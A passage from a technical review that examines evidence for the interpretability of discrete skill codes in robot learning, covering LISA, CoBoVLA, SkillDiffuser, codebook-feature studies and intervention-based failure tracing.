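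LOReL's instructions suit this procedure well. Its six test tasks are mostly worded differently, although rephrasings such as "shut container" bring the total to 77 instructions. Episodes last 20 steps, so the robot chooses a code only twice. The heat map for 20 codes is mostly dark, with a few bright cells in each column. The group shows word clouds for four codes and interprets one as closing the drawer and another as turning the faucet left.

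Garg and colleagues conclude that certain codes correspond strongly to certain words "and by extension, tasks". The inference from words to tasks is weak because the procedure never checks what the robot did. An episode in which the arm misses the drawer adds "close" and "drawer" to the cloud just as a successful one does. The paper's appendix names code 4 "turn faucet left", yet LISA turned the faucet left in 0% of trials in the individual task results. The word cloud and the results may come from different training runs, but under this procedure a code could have a word cloud that clearly matches one task even if the robot failed that task every time.

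BabyAI's instructions are harder to separate because they use a small vocabulary of colours, objects and a few verbs, and they can be long. One 20-word example from the hardest level involves two keys, an open door and a yellow ball. Recorded solutions at that level average 84 steps, which means eight or nine choices of code, and each chosen code is linked to all 20 words. Garg and colleagues present a heat map of 100 BabyAI codes as evidence that different words activate different codes. In the appendix, however, they note that several codes go with the same words because so many instructions share those words, and that clean word clouds are hard to produce. The display therefore works worst for long commands with several parts, which are the main reason for having skills.

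A further experiment makes a better case for LISA. The group started the robot with the drawer wide open and varied only the instruction. "Close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer" each produced code 14 in all 20 runs. Eight commands for other actions on the drawer, such as "pull drawer", never produced it, and neither did four commands to close or push the mug or the faucet. The robot therefore doesn't choose code 14 merely because it sees an open drawer or because the instruction contains "close" or "drawer". These results are good evidence that one code responds to one meaning in the instruction, although the robot failed at "push container". Testing the link from the code to the robot's behaviour requires a different experiment, such as fixing the code by hand, which the group also tried.

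### LISA's mutual-information estimate

Garg and colleagues also measured the link between language and codes using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the instruction makes no difference to which code the robot uses, and 2 bits if the instruction always determines which of four equally common codes it uses.

One could estimate this by counting how often each code occurs with each instruction. The group instead uses distances between vectors. Let $x$ be an embedding that combines the instruction and the state, and let $e_k$ be the codebook entries. The published program gives each code a probability that falls with its distance from $x$:

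$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x - e_k\|^2/2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|x - e_j\|^2/2\right)}$$

It then averages these probabilities over a batch of $B$ embeddings to get $\bar{p}$, and computes

$$\hat{I} = \mathcal{H}(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathcal{H}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The estimate is high when each embedding lies much closer to one entry than to the rest and different embeddings lie close to different entries. On BabyAI's hardest level, it rises during training for a range of codebook sizes and horizons, and the settings with higher estimates also tended to complete more tasks.

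The number depends on the scale of the vectors, though. If two codes are a distance of 1 apart and half the embeddings lie exactly on each, the formula gives each embedding a probability of 0.62 for its own code and 0.38 for the other, and the estimate is 0.04 bits. If training moves the codes to a distance of 4, the estimate rises to almost 1 bit. The robot picks the same codes in both cases, and counting those choices would give 1 bit each time. A rising curve can therefore mean that the vectors have spread out while the use of the codes has stayed the same.

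The embedding also contains the state, so the estimate could be just as high if the codes ignored the instruction and recorded only which room the agent was in. The formula does not use the agent's actions. A high value shows that the skill predictor separates its inputs into groups that match the codebook, which is useful for spotting a training failure but is little evidence of what any code means.

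### Word displays in later systems

*SkillDiffuser* (Liang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) keeps LISA's way of choosing codes but replaces the low-level policy. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a usable output remains. Given the chosen code, the model generates a sequence of future states, and another network computes the actions that lead from each state to the next.

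They also kept LISA's heat maps. On LOReL, they count 11 learned skills among 20 codes by looking for columns with bright spots. A separate table lists 17 codes in use, with counts from 2 to 30. If both describe the same model, the robot used six codes that they did not count as skills. The heat map's scaling can also mislead. Each column shows shares of a total, so a code used once, for "close drawer", gets two very bright cells and looks sharper than a code used 30 times for slightly varied commands.

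According to the same table, the crediting rule was ambiguous in 80 of 144 successful episodes. Each of those 80 used two codes, and the rule credited both with the whole instruction, even if one only moved the arm into position.

On Meta-World, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, Liang and colleagues found eight skills, with names such as "open push window" and "open door with revolving joint". The names are strings of words from the instructions, and the second mostly describes the door. The robot completed only 23.3% of the Meta-World tasks, so even a correct name would often describe what the user asked for rather than what the robot achieved.

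LCSD, which Ju, Yang and colleagues presented in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (2024), links codes to words during training. A decoder must reproduce an embedding of the whole instruction from the sequence of distinct codes in an episode. Another procedure resets rarely used codes early in training. Ju, Yang and colleagues claim that LCSD's skills are more interpretable than those of earlier methods, and their main evidence is a pair of heat maps for LOReL. In LISA's map, the tasks fall under only two kinds of skill and most codes are unused, whereas in LCSD's map all 20 codes are used and many correspond to particular words.

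The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the LISA map comes from a failed rerun. When Ju and colleagues ran the official program, it completed 6.7% of the LOReL tasks from full state information, compared with the 66.7% that Garg and colleagues reported. Ju and colleagues attribute the failure to codebook collapse, though collecting their own LOReL dataset may have contributed. Adding their resetting procedure to LISA raised its success rate to 43.4%, and a heat map of that version would have been a fairer comparison. The figure shows that LCSD avoids collapse, but a model can use all its codes without any of them having a clear meaning. The failed rerun is also slight evidence that LISA's skills are unstable across training runs, since a second team retrained it and did not get a similar set.

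One code in LCSD's own map covers two behaviours, described as "rotate handle rightward and open drawer". LCSD considers this reasonable because the faucet stands in front of the drawer, so the arm can conveniently move the handle while opening the drawer. That may be right, but the crediting rule would produce the same mixture if the code had merely been active during commands that mentioned both objects. Only looking at the movements could show which explanation is correct. Agreement with words is also partly built into LCSD, since the training loss rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the instruction.

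A more basic limit applies to all three systems. Someone who gives a robot the command "close drawer" already knows those words, so a code that repeats them adds little unless it also indicates what the robot will do next, for example that it is reaching for the handle or has misunderstood the command.

### Replays in Hopper and AntMaze

Discrete Diffusion Skills, the method of Qiao and colleagues, uses no language, so its demonstrations have to show behaviour. The encoder is a transformer. The decoder is again a diffusion model, which produces an action at every time step in five denoising steps, guided by the code and the current state.

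The group trained the models for these displays with only four codes, compared with 16 in the benchmark tests. One of these models controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The paper shows two of its four codes as series of overlaid stick figures and describes one as smoother and the other as more aggressive. The difference is visible, but nobody could predict from those adjectives where the foot will land. The training data, Hopper-Medium-Expert, combines recordings of a mediocre controller and a good one. The two codes may only reflect which controller produced the recording, which would be a sensible distinction but not a skill in the way that "open the drawer" is.

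The AntMaze displays contain more information. For each of two mazes, the group replays codes from three starting positions and draws the paths in different colours. Different codes take the robot different ways from the same start. This is direct evidence that the codes are distinct and, unlike a word cloud, it comes from what the robot did. Other pictures show successful runs in which the high-level policy switches between codes as the robot moves through the maze.

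But Qiao and colleagues also remark that one skill "can exhibit completely different behaviors depending on the agent's position", which they treat as a sign of rich interaction between skill and state. This makes the codes much harder for a person to read, because a name learned at one starting position may be wrong at another, as in the kitchen example. The pictures cover three starting positions per maze, which is enough to show the problem but not to determine how many names each code would need.

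The group notes, for example, that a single code, drawn in green, appears able to complete the whole task in the larger maze, although single-code replays succeed relatively rarely. The robot has to turn corners on the way, so the code must mean more than "walk left". It may mean something closer to "follow the usual route from here", in which case its meaning depends on the maze and the recordings.

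The paper concludes from "visual analysis" that the discrete space is more interpretable than the continuous one, although all the replays are of discrete skills. It recommends discrete skills where transparency and safety matter, such as in autonomous driving.

### Plots of the latent space

In *Discrete Policy*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a tennis ball in a tube. Their encoder compresses a chunk of actions and joint positions into codebook vectors, and a diffusion model later generates such vectors from the instruction and camera images. They plot the learned features with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Similar movements from different tasks land near each other, so they interpret one area of the plot as "placing" and another as "picking".

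This evidence has one advantage over a word cloud, which is that the encoder never receives the instruction, so the groups must come from the movements. But the actions are positions and orientations of the robot's hand, and picking and placing may happen in different parts of the workspace, so the groups could partly reflect where the hand was.

The plotting method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it does not preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them. With some settings, it can break an evenly spread cloud of points into clumps. The commitment loss can also make the plot look clumpy, as it could with the reaches spread evenly around a circle.

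The names also apply to areas of the plot, not to codes. Wu and colleagues tested codebooks with 256 to 1,024 entries and got their best results with eight latent vectors per chunk of actions. A reader can't tell what a particular entry means from the fact that picking movements lie near each other. A continuous skill space could show the same grouping, since the areas would exist whether or not the model rounded each point to a codebook entry.

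*PlayFusion* (Chen, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) includes a smaller demonstration. The robot learns from "play", recordings of people operating it without a fixed task, which are labelled with instructions afterwards. The model has one codebook for the instruction and another inside the diffusion model that generates the actions. For a few real-world trajectories, Chen and colleagues show the embeddings as rows of a picture and compare them by eye. Rows that share a skill, such as taking the lid off a pan or grasping a carrot, have similar patterns. They take this as a sign that the skill space is "somewhat discretized", which is unsurprising because they built codebooks into the model. The similarity between related skills is more informative, but it is a matter of degree, as it would be in a continuous space.

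### Who picks the codes and names them

In all six papers, the authors name the codes after looking at the results. Someone who has just read "close" and "drawer" in a word cloud will probably see a closing movement in the accompanying video. None of these displays tests whether an outsider could name a code from the behaviour alone, or whether two people naming it separately would agree.

Researchers also choose which codes to show. The main LISA paper has word clouds for four of 20 LOReL codes, Liang and colleagues show eight for LOReL, and Qiao and colleagues show two of four for Hopper. A reader who sees only the clearest examples cannot tell how much of the codebook is that clear. Heat maps avoid this problem because they include every code, clear or not.

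Even a replay that looks correct should be compared with a random baseline. Liang and colleagues report that on LOReL, a random policy closes the drawer in 52% of trials. A single clip of a drawer closing under a code named "close drawer" is therefore weak evidence for the name, which becomes convincing only if the drawer closes in far more than 52% of trials. For turning the faucet left, the random policy succeeds in 24% of trials and LISA in 0%.

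The displays show that training without skill labels can produce some codes that go with recognisably different commands or movements, so codes are not always arbitrary. LISA's code 14 is the clearest example for language, and the AntMaze paths are the clearest for behaviour. The displays also give researchers specific names for codes to test.

### The missing continuous skills

The displays cannot support the claim that discrete skills are easier to interpret than continuous ones, because that would require displaying both kinds. Most of the papers trained a model without a codebook, or with fewer codebooks, that could have served as a starting point for that comparison.

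| Source | Display of discrete codes | Nearest alternative in the same paper | Did the authors display the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Heat maps, word clouds, replays | LISA with continuous skills | No |
| Qiao and colleagues | Replays | Continuous skills from the same recordings | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Heat maps, word clouds | Diffusion planner without a skill codebook | No |
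| Ju and colleagues | Heat maps | Diffusion policy that receives the instruction directly | No |
| Wu and colleagues | t-SNE plots | Diffusion Policy, a different architecture | Yes, with t-SNE |
| Chen and colleagues | Embeddings of a few trajectories | Versions with one of the two codebooks removed | No |

Wu and colleagues come closest to comparing discrete and continuous skills. They find that the features of Diffusion Policy, a widely used robot controller, are fragmented and overlap a good deal, while those of their own model form clearer groups. But Diffusion Policy generates actions directly, without a skill latent, so the two plots reflect different model designs as well as the difference between discrete and continuous. A fair comparison would use the same encoder and decoder as their model, without the quantisation step.

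Garg and colleagues had such a counterpart, a version of LISA with continuous skills that they trained to compare success rates. They wrote that continuous skills were harder to interpret and choose, but showed no heat map or replay of them. Qiao and colleagues trained continuous skills on the AntMaze recordings to see how fast a robot could learn with them, but did not replay them either.

Qiao and colleagues could have produced the missing display with little extra work by encoding the AntMaze recordings with the continuous model, grouping the latents into four clusters and replaying the centre of each from the same starting positions. The resulting four coloured paths might have looked just as readable as the four they published.

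## Interventions: setting a code and tracing failures

A code can accompany a behaviour without causing it, because the low-level policy also receives the current state and its actions may not depend on the code. For example, a robot might close the drawer whenever it is open and turn the tap whenever the drawer is shut. If the high-level policy outputs code 1 when the drawer is open and code 2 when it is shut, code 1 will accompany every closing movement. Replays of normal episodes would then support naming code 1 "close drawer", even though the code has no effect on the robot.

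To find out, a person can start the robot in front of an open drawer, set code 1 by hand, and then repeat the run with code 2. The effect of the code on a behaviour $b$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta = P(b \mid \mathrm{do}(k), s) - P(b \mid \mathrm{do}(k'), s)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(k)$ means that a person has set the code to $k$, whatever the high-level policy would have chosen, and $k'$ is another code for comparison. In the example, the robot closes the drawer under both codes, so $\Delta$ is zero. If code 1 really controlled the movement, $\Delta$ would be close to 1.

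### LISA with a person choosing the codes

Garg and colleagues switched off LISA's skill predictor and kept code 14 active for a whole LOReL episode. The word cloud for code 14 suggests closing the drawer, and the robot closed the drawer. The paper reports "a high degree of success" across starting positions and seeds but doesn't give the number of runs. That number matters because a random policy succeeds at this task 52% of the time, so it would succeed in all of five runs about 4% of the time and in all of ten runs about 0.1% of the time.

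Code 14's name is probably still right. LISA closed the drawer in 100% of trials when given the command to do so, and three of the four phrasings of that command always produced code 14 in the group's open-drawer check. Together with the fixed-code run, which sets the code directly, this check of different wordings connects the command to the code and the code to a movement. There is much less evidence for the other 19 codes. The appendix shows fixed-code behaviour for two of them, and one is code 4, which is named after the faucet task that LISA never completed.

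Checking for cues made sense because a robot's surroundings can reveal a lot about its task. In *ReSteer* (2026), a simple classifier could identify a robot's task from its visual latents, without the instruction, once the robot's actions had begun to change the scene. LISA chooses its second code halfway through a 20-step LOReL episode, when a drawer may already be moving. The open-drawer check rules out the simplest version of this problem.

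The fourth phrasing, "push container", failed, and the paper doesn't report which code the robot used. If it was code 14, the error was in the low-level policy; otherwise, it was in the skill predictor. Readable codes should make it easy to tell which. LISA's success rate fell from 40% with familiar wording to 20% when both the noun and the verb were new, so there were plenty of failures to trace this way.

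Garg and colleagues also tried letting a person replace the skill predictor. For "close drawer and turn faucet right", they picked codes 14 and 2 from the word clouds and ran each for 20 steps. They show one success and one failure, in which the robot closes the drawer and then pulls it open again while trying to turn the faucet. They give no success rate for planning by hand, but describe it as working less well than the trained skill predictor, which completed only about 21% of unseen two-part commands. They argue that this is because a code depends on both the language and the trajectory so far, and people can interpret only the language. For example, the word cloud for code 2 shows which commands go with it, but not where the arm has to be for it to work.

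LISA did not learn separate codes for colours and directions, which the group had also hoped to find. The six test tasks include "move black mug right" and "move white mug down", and separate codes might have been combined into "move white mug right". Their absence is unsurprising because LISA's low-level policy receives one code at a time. A code that meant only "white" would not tell the arm which direction to move, and the policy would no longer have that code once it received the one for "right".

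### How CoBoVLA separates words from movements

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses several codes at once and separates language from movement more strictly. It targets a weakness of vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Most VLAs do this in one network, so when the robot fails, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the instruction or moved the arm badly.

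They use a test from *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,092 paraphrases of ten instructions from LIBERO-Goal, another part of the LIBERO collection. All ten tasks start from the same kitchen scene, so only the words indicate which one the person wants. "Turn on the stove" becomes "Fire up the stove" or, more indirectly, "The stove is still off". When Kim and colleagues tested seven versions of existing VLAs on the paraphrases, success rates dropped by 23 to 52 percentage points.

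CoBoVLA has three stages. The first, a text encoder, turns the instruction into six codes for each step, all chosen from a shared list of 32. A "step" is a whole task, such as putting the bowl on the stove, so an instruction that asks for two tasks gets two sets of six. To create the codes, Arora and colleagues trained a network on pairs of paraphrases. The codes for one sentence had to predict the codes for the other and allow a decoder to write the other sentence. They then trained a smaller encoder to give every paraphrase the same codes as its standard instruction. A language model supplied 27,222 training paraphrases, and they removed the 74 that matched a test sentence.

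The second stage, the planner, takes the step codes, the camera images and the robot's state, and outputs action codes for the next three segments of motion. The action codes come from a separate codebook learned from demonstrations. Each segment has a coarse code and a finer correction, as in residual quantisation, with 32 entries at each level. Segments last from 6 to 192 time steps, so they can follow the natural length of a movement better than LISA's ten-step windows.

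An algorithm cuts each demonstration into segments by finding the description that takes the fewest bits. Each segment takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits for its fine code and $\log_2 187 \approx 7.5$ bits for its length, which has 187 possible values. Its coarse code adds more bits, but fewer if it often follows the previous segment's coarse code in that task. Another cut is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than about 12.5 bits.

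The third stage, the actor, turns the action codes, images and state into motor commands. It receives neither the instruction nor the step codes. The instruction can therefore affect the robot only through the step codes, which depend only on the instruction. In LISA, too, the instruction affects the robot only through the chosen skills, but the skill predictor also uses the robot's observations and makes a new choice every ten steps.

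### Tracing 772 failures

The robot ran each paraphrase once. Stage one produced the expected step codes for 3,459 of them, and the other 633 fell into three groups.

| Step codes from stage one | Paraphrases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Another of the ten tasks | 181 | 0% |
| None of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |
| Right task, plus a second step nobody asked for | 35 | 100% |
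| All | 4,092 | 81.1% |

With the standard wording, the robot succeeded in 91.4% of 500 episodes. Paraphrases that produced the expected codes barely lowered that rate, but with the 633 paraphrases that produced unexpected codes, the robot succeeded only 27.2% of the time.

The misread paraphrases may belong to harder tasks, which could explain some of that gap. To allow for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the result of each of the 633 episodes with the result of the standard instruction for the same task and starting state, which raised the overall success rate from 81.1% to 91.3%. Although this substitution would be a guess in most systems, here it is nearly as good as rerunning the episodes with the right codes, because those codes would have given the planner and the actor the same information as the standard instruction did.

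The step codes clearly control which task the robot attempts. The 181 episodes with another task's codes come closest to setting a code by hand. Nothing after stage one receives the words, so the effect is the same as if a person had entered the other task's codes. None of the 181 achieved the requested goal, and in 175 of them the paper counts the robot as carrying out the other task. That count comes from comparing the planner's action codes with those in each task's demonstrations, so it doesn't establish that the robot finished the other task. The comparison identifies the right task in 93.7% of successful standard episodes, so it is fairly reliable, and 175 out of 181 is far more than chance would produce with ten tasks.

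The 417 paraphrases with unfamiliar codes are harder to interpret, because a list that names the ten known code strings has no entry for them. An unfamiliar code could still serve as a warning. If the robot had stopped and asked for different wording in all 417 cases, it would have avoided about 280 failures and given up about 137 successes.

The robot failed 772 times in total. In 461 of these failures (59.7%), the step codes were wrong. In another 90, the step codes were right but the planner's action codes looked most like those for a different task. In the remaining 221, both sets of codes matched the task but the robot still failed, for instance by not getting the wine bottle onto the rack. An engineer can act on this breakdown, because retraining stage one requires only text and takes minutes for the encoder and about an hour for its codebook.

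### The sideboard error

The step codes for "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" are 16 16 16 27 16 16. The paraphrase "situate the container on top of the storage unit" renames both objects but gets the same six codes, and the robot puts the bowl on the cabinet. "Put the bowl on top of the sideboard" gets 13 13 13 27 13 13, the codes for "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot puts it on the plate. Of 34 paraphrases that called the cabinet a sideboard, 32 went wrong this way. Stage one runs before the arm moves, so anyone with the list of ten code strings could spot the mistake in time to stop the robot.

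The codes seem to have parts that a person could learn. Arora and colleagues interpret the fourth position as the object and the other five as the goal. When the robot has to put the wine bottle on the cabinet instead of the bowl, only the fourth code changes, from 27 to 17, which fits this interpretation. 17 would then mean the wine bottle, 16 the top of the cabinet and 27 the bowl.

The reading doesn't hold across all ten tasks. Code 13 stands for the plate when the object is the bowl, but for the rack when the object is the wine bottle. The same error, 13 in place of 16, therefore sends the bowl to the plate and the wine bottle to the rack, and the wine bottle error happened 41 times. Code 27 also appears in the fourth position for "turn on the stove" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", neither of which involves a bowl. A person needs the whole string to know what the robot will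 do, so the string works much like a serial number for the task.

### Two tasks in one sentence

Arora and colleagues also gave the robot sentences that asked for two tasks in a row, such as opening the middle drawer and then moving the wine bottle to the rack. The robot had no demonstrations of such pairs. Stage one produced both sets of codes in the right order for 138 of 160 sentences, and the robot completed both tasks in 78 episodes, or 48.8%.

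The codes also help to locate failures here. Stage one caused only 18 of the 82 failures. In 22 others, the robot undid the first task while attempting the second. The worst cases involved opening a drawer and then moving an object. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 episodes but closed it again in 18, because the arm swept past it on the way to the bowl or the bottle. LISA failed in a similar way when a person chained its codes. CoBoVLA had these failures even though, unlike LISA, it used a scripted movement to return the arm to its starting pose between the two tasks. Both codes were named correctly in these episodes, but neither name described the side effects the movement would have in an unfamiliar scene.

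### Why the errors are traceable

CoBoVLA's step codes pass a much stricter test than word clouds provide. But each step code covers a whole task, which can take 90 time steps or more, so it is not quite the kind of code meant in the claim about readable skills. The action codes are closer in length to a skill, and many of them match simple motions such as lifting, but the paper reports no test in which a person writes a new sequence of action codes and the arm follows it. For short movements, LISA's code 14 is still the better example of an intervention.

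Learning the step codes was also an easier task than learning LISA's codes. Stage one has to sort sentences into ten known instructions, and its training data included more than 100 paraphrases of each. Its codes are consistent across paraphrases because the training loss rewarded consistency. This is a good way to get readable codes for someone who operates the robot. But the result supports supervision with language, and provides little evidence about whether quantising movements produces meaningful skills without that supervision.

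With only ten instructions, a numbered list might do as well. *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026) replaced the language input to a robot policy with one of 40 task numbers. Its smallest successful model, with about half a million parameters, completed 95% of standard LIBERO episodes. Shuffling the numbers in a slightly larger version cut success from 96.75% to roughly chance level, so the number determined which task the robot attempted. People had assigned the numbers, so the meaning of each was known from the start. If a program using such a list translated "sideboard" into the number for the plate task, the mistake would also be visible before the robot moved.

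These results also don't show how well the codes would work outside the simulator. All of CoBoVLA's test episodes were simulated, and the scene always contained the objects mentioned in the ten instructions. A person in a real kitchen might ask for something those instructions don't cover, and stage one would still have to output some combination of its 32 codes. In the tests, 417 sentences already received a combination that matched none of the ten tasks, though all 417 were paraphrases of known instructions.

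Failures are probably traceable mostly because the design is modular. The step codes are the only route from the words to the arm, so an engineer can examine them to tell whether a failure arose before or after that point. The same would be true if stage one passed on a continuous vector.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did something like this with continuous features. In a model called VLA-Adapter, they replaced the language features that a paraphrase produced just before the final block with those of the standard instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%, so the fault lay in the features that the paraphrase produced and in the later layers' sensitivity to them. In two other models, which mix language and vision throughout the network, no replacement at a single layer removed more than 31% of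 the difference in the predicted actions. All three models use continuous features, so the different results must come from how information flows through the models. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, likewise controlled a robot by writing continuous vectors into its network.

Researchers can roughly diagnose a failure without looking inside the model. Kim and colleagues averaged the successful trajectories for each task and measured how far each failed trajectory strayed from that average. If it strayed further than any successful one had, they counted the failure as a planning error, meaning the robot had probably set off to do the wrong thing. They counted 80% to 96% of failures as planning errors, depending on the model. The method works for any robot, whether its skills are discrete or continuous, but only after the robot has failed.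 CoBoVLA's codes allow an earlier diagnosis and also identify the task the robot is about to attempt.

### Could a continuous latent pass the same tests?

LISA's fixed-code test is easy to adapt to continuous skills. A researcher could average the latents of several drawer-closing segments, hold that average fixed throughout each episode, and count how often the drawer closes.

For CoBoVLA's test, an engineer would need a way to put a name to a continuous vector. The simplest is to store the vector $\bar{z}_j$ that each standard instruction $j$ produces and look up the nearest one:

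$$\hat{\jmath}(z) = \arg\min_{j} \, \| z - \bar{z}_j \|$$

This lookup is much like quantisation, except that the engineer uses the result only to read the latent, and the planner still receives $z$ itself. Suppose the cabinet task lies at 0 on some axis, the plate task at 1, and the sideboard sentence at 0.6. The lookup would report the plate task, as CoBoVLA's codes did, and the engineer could again see the error before the robot moved.

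A planner with quantised input receives exactly 1, as it would for any clear request for the plate, so the engineer can learn from the name everything the planner receives about the instruction. A planner with continuous input receives 0.6, and it might go to the plate, to the cabinet or to somewhere between them. Discrete codes have an advantage here, because two sentences with the same code can lead to different behaviour only through the state or chance. The value 0.6 is still useful because it shows that the sentence was a borderline case, which the code 13 alone does not. An engineer could get both benefits by using quantised codes and also recording the distance before rounding.

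Arora and colleagues trained a version of the planner on the unquantised vectors, and it completed fewer tasks than the discrete version. They did not repeat the failure analysis for it, so nobody knows whether a nearest-neighbour lookup would have predicted its wrong turns as well as the codes predicted the discrete version's.

The nearest available evidence comes from Yin and Zhang, who gave three continuous models paraphrased instructions and compared the predicted actions with those that each of the ten standard instructions would produce in the same situation. The closest match was the right instruction in 94% of cases for the largest model, $\pi_{0.5}$, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for the small model SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. So a continuous model's output can often be matched to a named task before the arm moves. However, the match poorly predicts the outcome for SmolVLA,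 which completed fewer than one in ten of the paraphrased tasks. The paper also doesn't report how often these models went on to do the wrong task after a wrong match, the figure needed for a comparison with CoBoVLA's 175 out of 181.

Arora and colleagues mention an even simpler alternative that they did not test. A program could compare each paraphrase with the ten original instructions and pass the closest instruction to an existing robot policy, whatever kind of latent that policy uses. If the program matched a paraphrase about the sideboard to "put the bowl on the plate", the robot could display that instruction before it moved, and a person could see the mistake without a list of codes.

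## Measurements: consistency, duplication and codebook size

The evidence for LISA's code 14 shows little about the other 19 codes. Scoring every code avoids this problem. Scores can measure how similar the things under one code are, how much two codes overlap, or how many codes the model uses. Such scores are uncommon for robot skills, so some of the most useful measurements come from a game-playing agent and from language models.

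### A consistency score for 512 codes

Eaton and colleagues studied IRIS, an agent that learns a game by building a predictive model of it. IRIS compresses each picture of the game into a combination of codes from a list of 512. A decoder rebuilds the picture from these codes, and a transformer predicts how the game will continue. They trained the agent on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, then recorded 127,434 steps of play over 714 episodes.

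To find out what each code stood for, they used Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients to estimate which parts of a picture mattered most. They applied it to one code at a time and cut out the patches with high values. They then passed each patch through ResNet50, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, which turns a patch into a vector. Similar patches should get vectors that point in similar directions. For a code $k$ with $n$ patches, the consistency score is

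$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(v_i, \bar{v}_k)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of patch $i$ and $\bar{v}_k$ is the average vector for the code. The score is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For comparison, the group computed the same score for randomly chosen patches.

Most codes scored barely higher than the random patches, and only a few scored much higher. These included codes for stone, grass and water, and code 46, which appeared on the numbers in the player's inventory, though some of them had exceptions. Eaton and colleagues also plotted the patches of ten high-scoring codes and found that only a handful formed tight groups. The patches of some codes formed several separate groups, which suggests that those codes have several meanings.

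A code with two meanings can still score fairly high. If half of a code's patches show water and half show stone, and the two kinds of vector are at right angles, every patch still has a cosine of 0.71 with the average. Rare codes also tend to score higher, because each patch is part of the average it is compared with. Four vectors at right angles to one another score 0.5, while 400 such vectors score 0.05. Both effects raise scores, so neither is likely to explain why most codes did badly.

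The group's explanation is that IRIS is trained to rebuild the whole picture from all its codes together. Nothing in the loss favours giving each object its own code. The image encoder is also deep enough for every latent vector to depend on the entire picture, so information about a tree on the left could end up in any code.

Eaton and colleagues also checked whether pairs of codes have clearer meanings than single codes. Codes 344 and 424 appeared together most often, at about 18% of their average frequency. In those cases each code corresponded to very consistent content, but all of them came from a single episode, in which neighbouring pictures look almost the same. Another pair also looked clear, but each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of observations. The group doubted that all the readable codes and pairs together would cover even 10% of observations without a great deal of analysis.

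These numbers have important limitations. Grad-CAM produced an empty map 90% of the time, and the group had to discard those cases. The remaining 205,231 maps cover 477 codes, but they may not be typical. ResNet50 was trained on photographs, so it may work poorly on small, blocky game pictures. The maps for a given code also tended to fall in the same region of the picture. A code could therefore consistently mean something like "whatever is in the lower left corner", which a comparison of patch contents would miss.

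The study's biggest limitation for robotics is that its codes describe pictures. In designs like LISA's, one skill code directs ten steps of behaviour by itself, which puts more pressure on it to stand for one kind of thing. So the study is strong evidence against the general idea that quantisation makes a network readable, but weaker evidence about skill codes.

### Better results in language models

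Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) got much more encouraging results in *Codebook Features*. They inserted codebooks into transformer layers, so that the network replaces an internal vector with the sum of the few codebook entries most similar to it. They first tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could be followed by any of ten others. They knew the true state at every point, so they could check the codes against it.

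Many codes consistently matched particular states. When one of these state codes was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, tuned to detect the state equally often, the figure was 70.5%. The codes also gave control over the network's predictions. Replacing the state codes in the feed-forward layers with those for another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to that state.

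In this test, the model that the group analysed had readable codes but generated fewer valid transitions. It used one code at a time in every codebook, and only 63.7% of its transitions were valid, compared with 96.8% for the model without codebooks. A version with codebooks only in its attention layers reached 96.4%, so codebooks don't always reduce validity this much. The test also suits codebooks well, because the data consist of separate states, and a single neuron is a weak baseline, because it is only one axis of a continuous space.

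On ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, for names beginning with B and for years in the 2000s. The average precision of these codes was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. However, they wrote the test patterns for codes that already seemed to have a simple meaning. They acknowledge that this may favour the codes, although they searched every neuron for the best match. Eaton and colleagues scored every code with usable maps, readable or not. Both results could be right, because a large codebook can contain many clear codes even if most of its codes are unclear.

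The text models also passed an intervention test. Switching on football codes raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. This took eight codes at once, in different parts of the network. Tamkin and colleagues accept that a network may spread one feature over several codes or put several features into one code.

In later layers of the network trained on the artificial machine, a single code often covered several states, which tended to have similar continuations. The researchers suspect that the network stops tracking its current state once it begins preparing its output. Skill training could likewise give pulling a drawer and dragging a mug the same code.

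### A dictionary of robot motions

The supplement to CoBoVLA has the most complete inventory of this kind for robots. In it, Arora and colleagues use demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks to describe all 32 first-level action codes, which stand for coarse segments of motion. The table below shows eight of these codes. The movement columns give the average total command to the robot's hand over a segment, in normalised units.

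| Code | Segments | Gripper | Forward | Sideways | Up | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 279 | open | +10.6 | +2.0 | −1.1 | 7 |
| 7 | 247 | open | −2.6 | −0.4 | −12.4 | 9 |
| 18 | 233 | closed | +7.7 | −4.3 | +10.6 | 6 |
| 9 | 148 | closed | −2.1 | +0.2 | −4.9 | 8 |
| 17 | 119 | closed | −0.8 | +0.4 | −4.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 261 | open | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 10 |
| 24 | 206 | closed | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 8 |
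| 28 | 121 | open | +1.9 | −0.3 | +2.1 | 10 |

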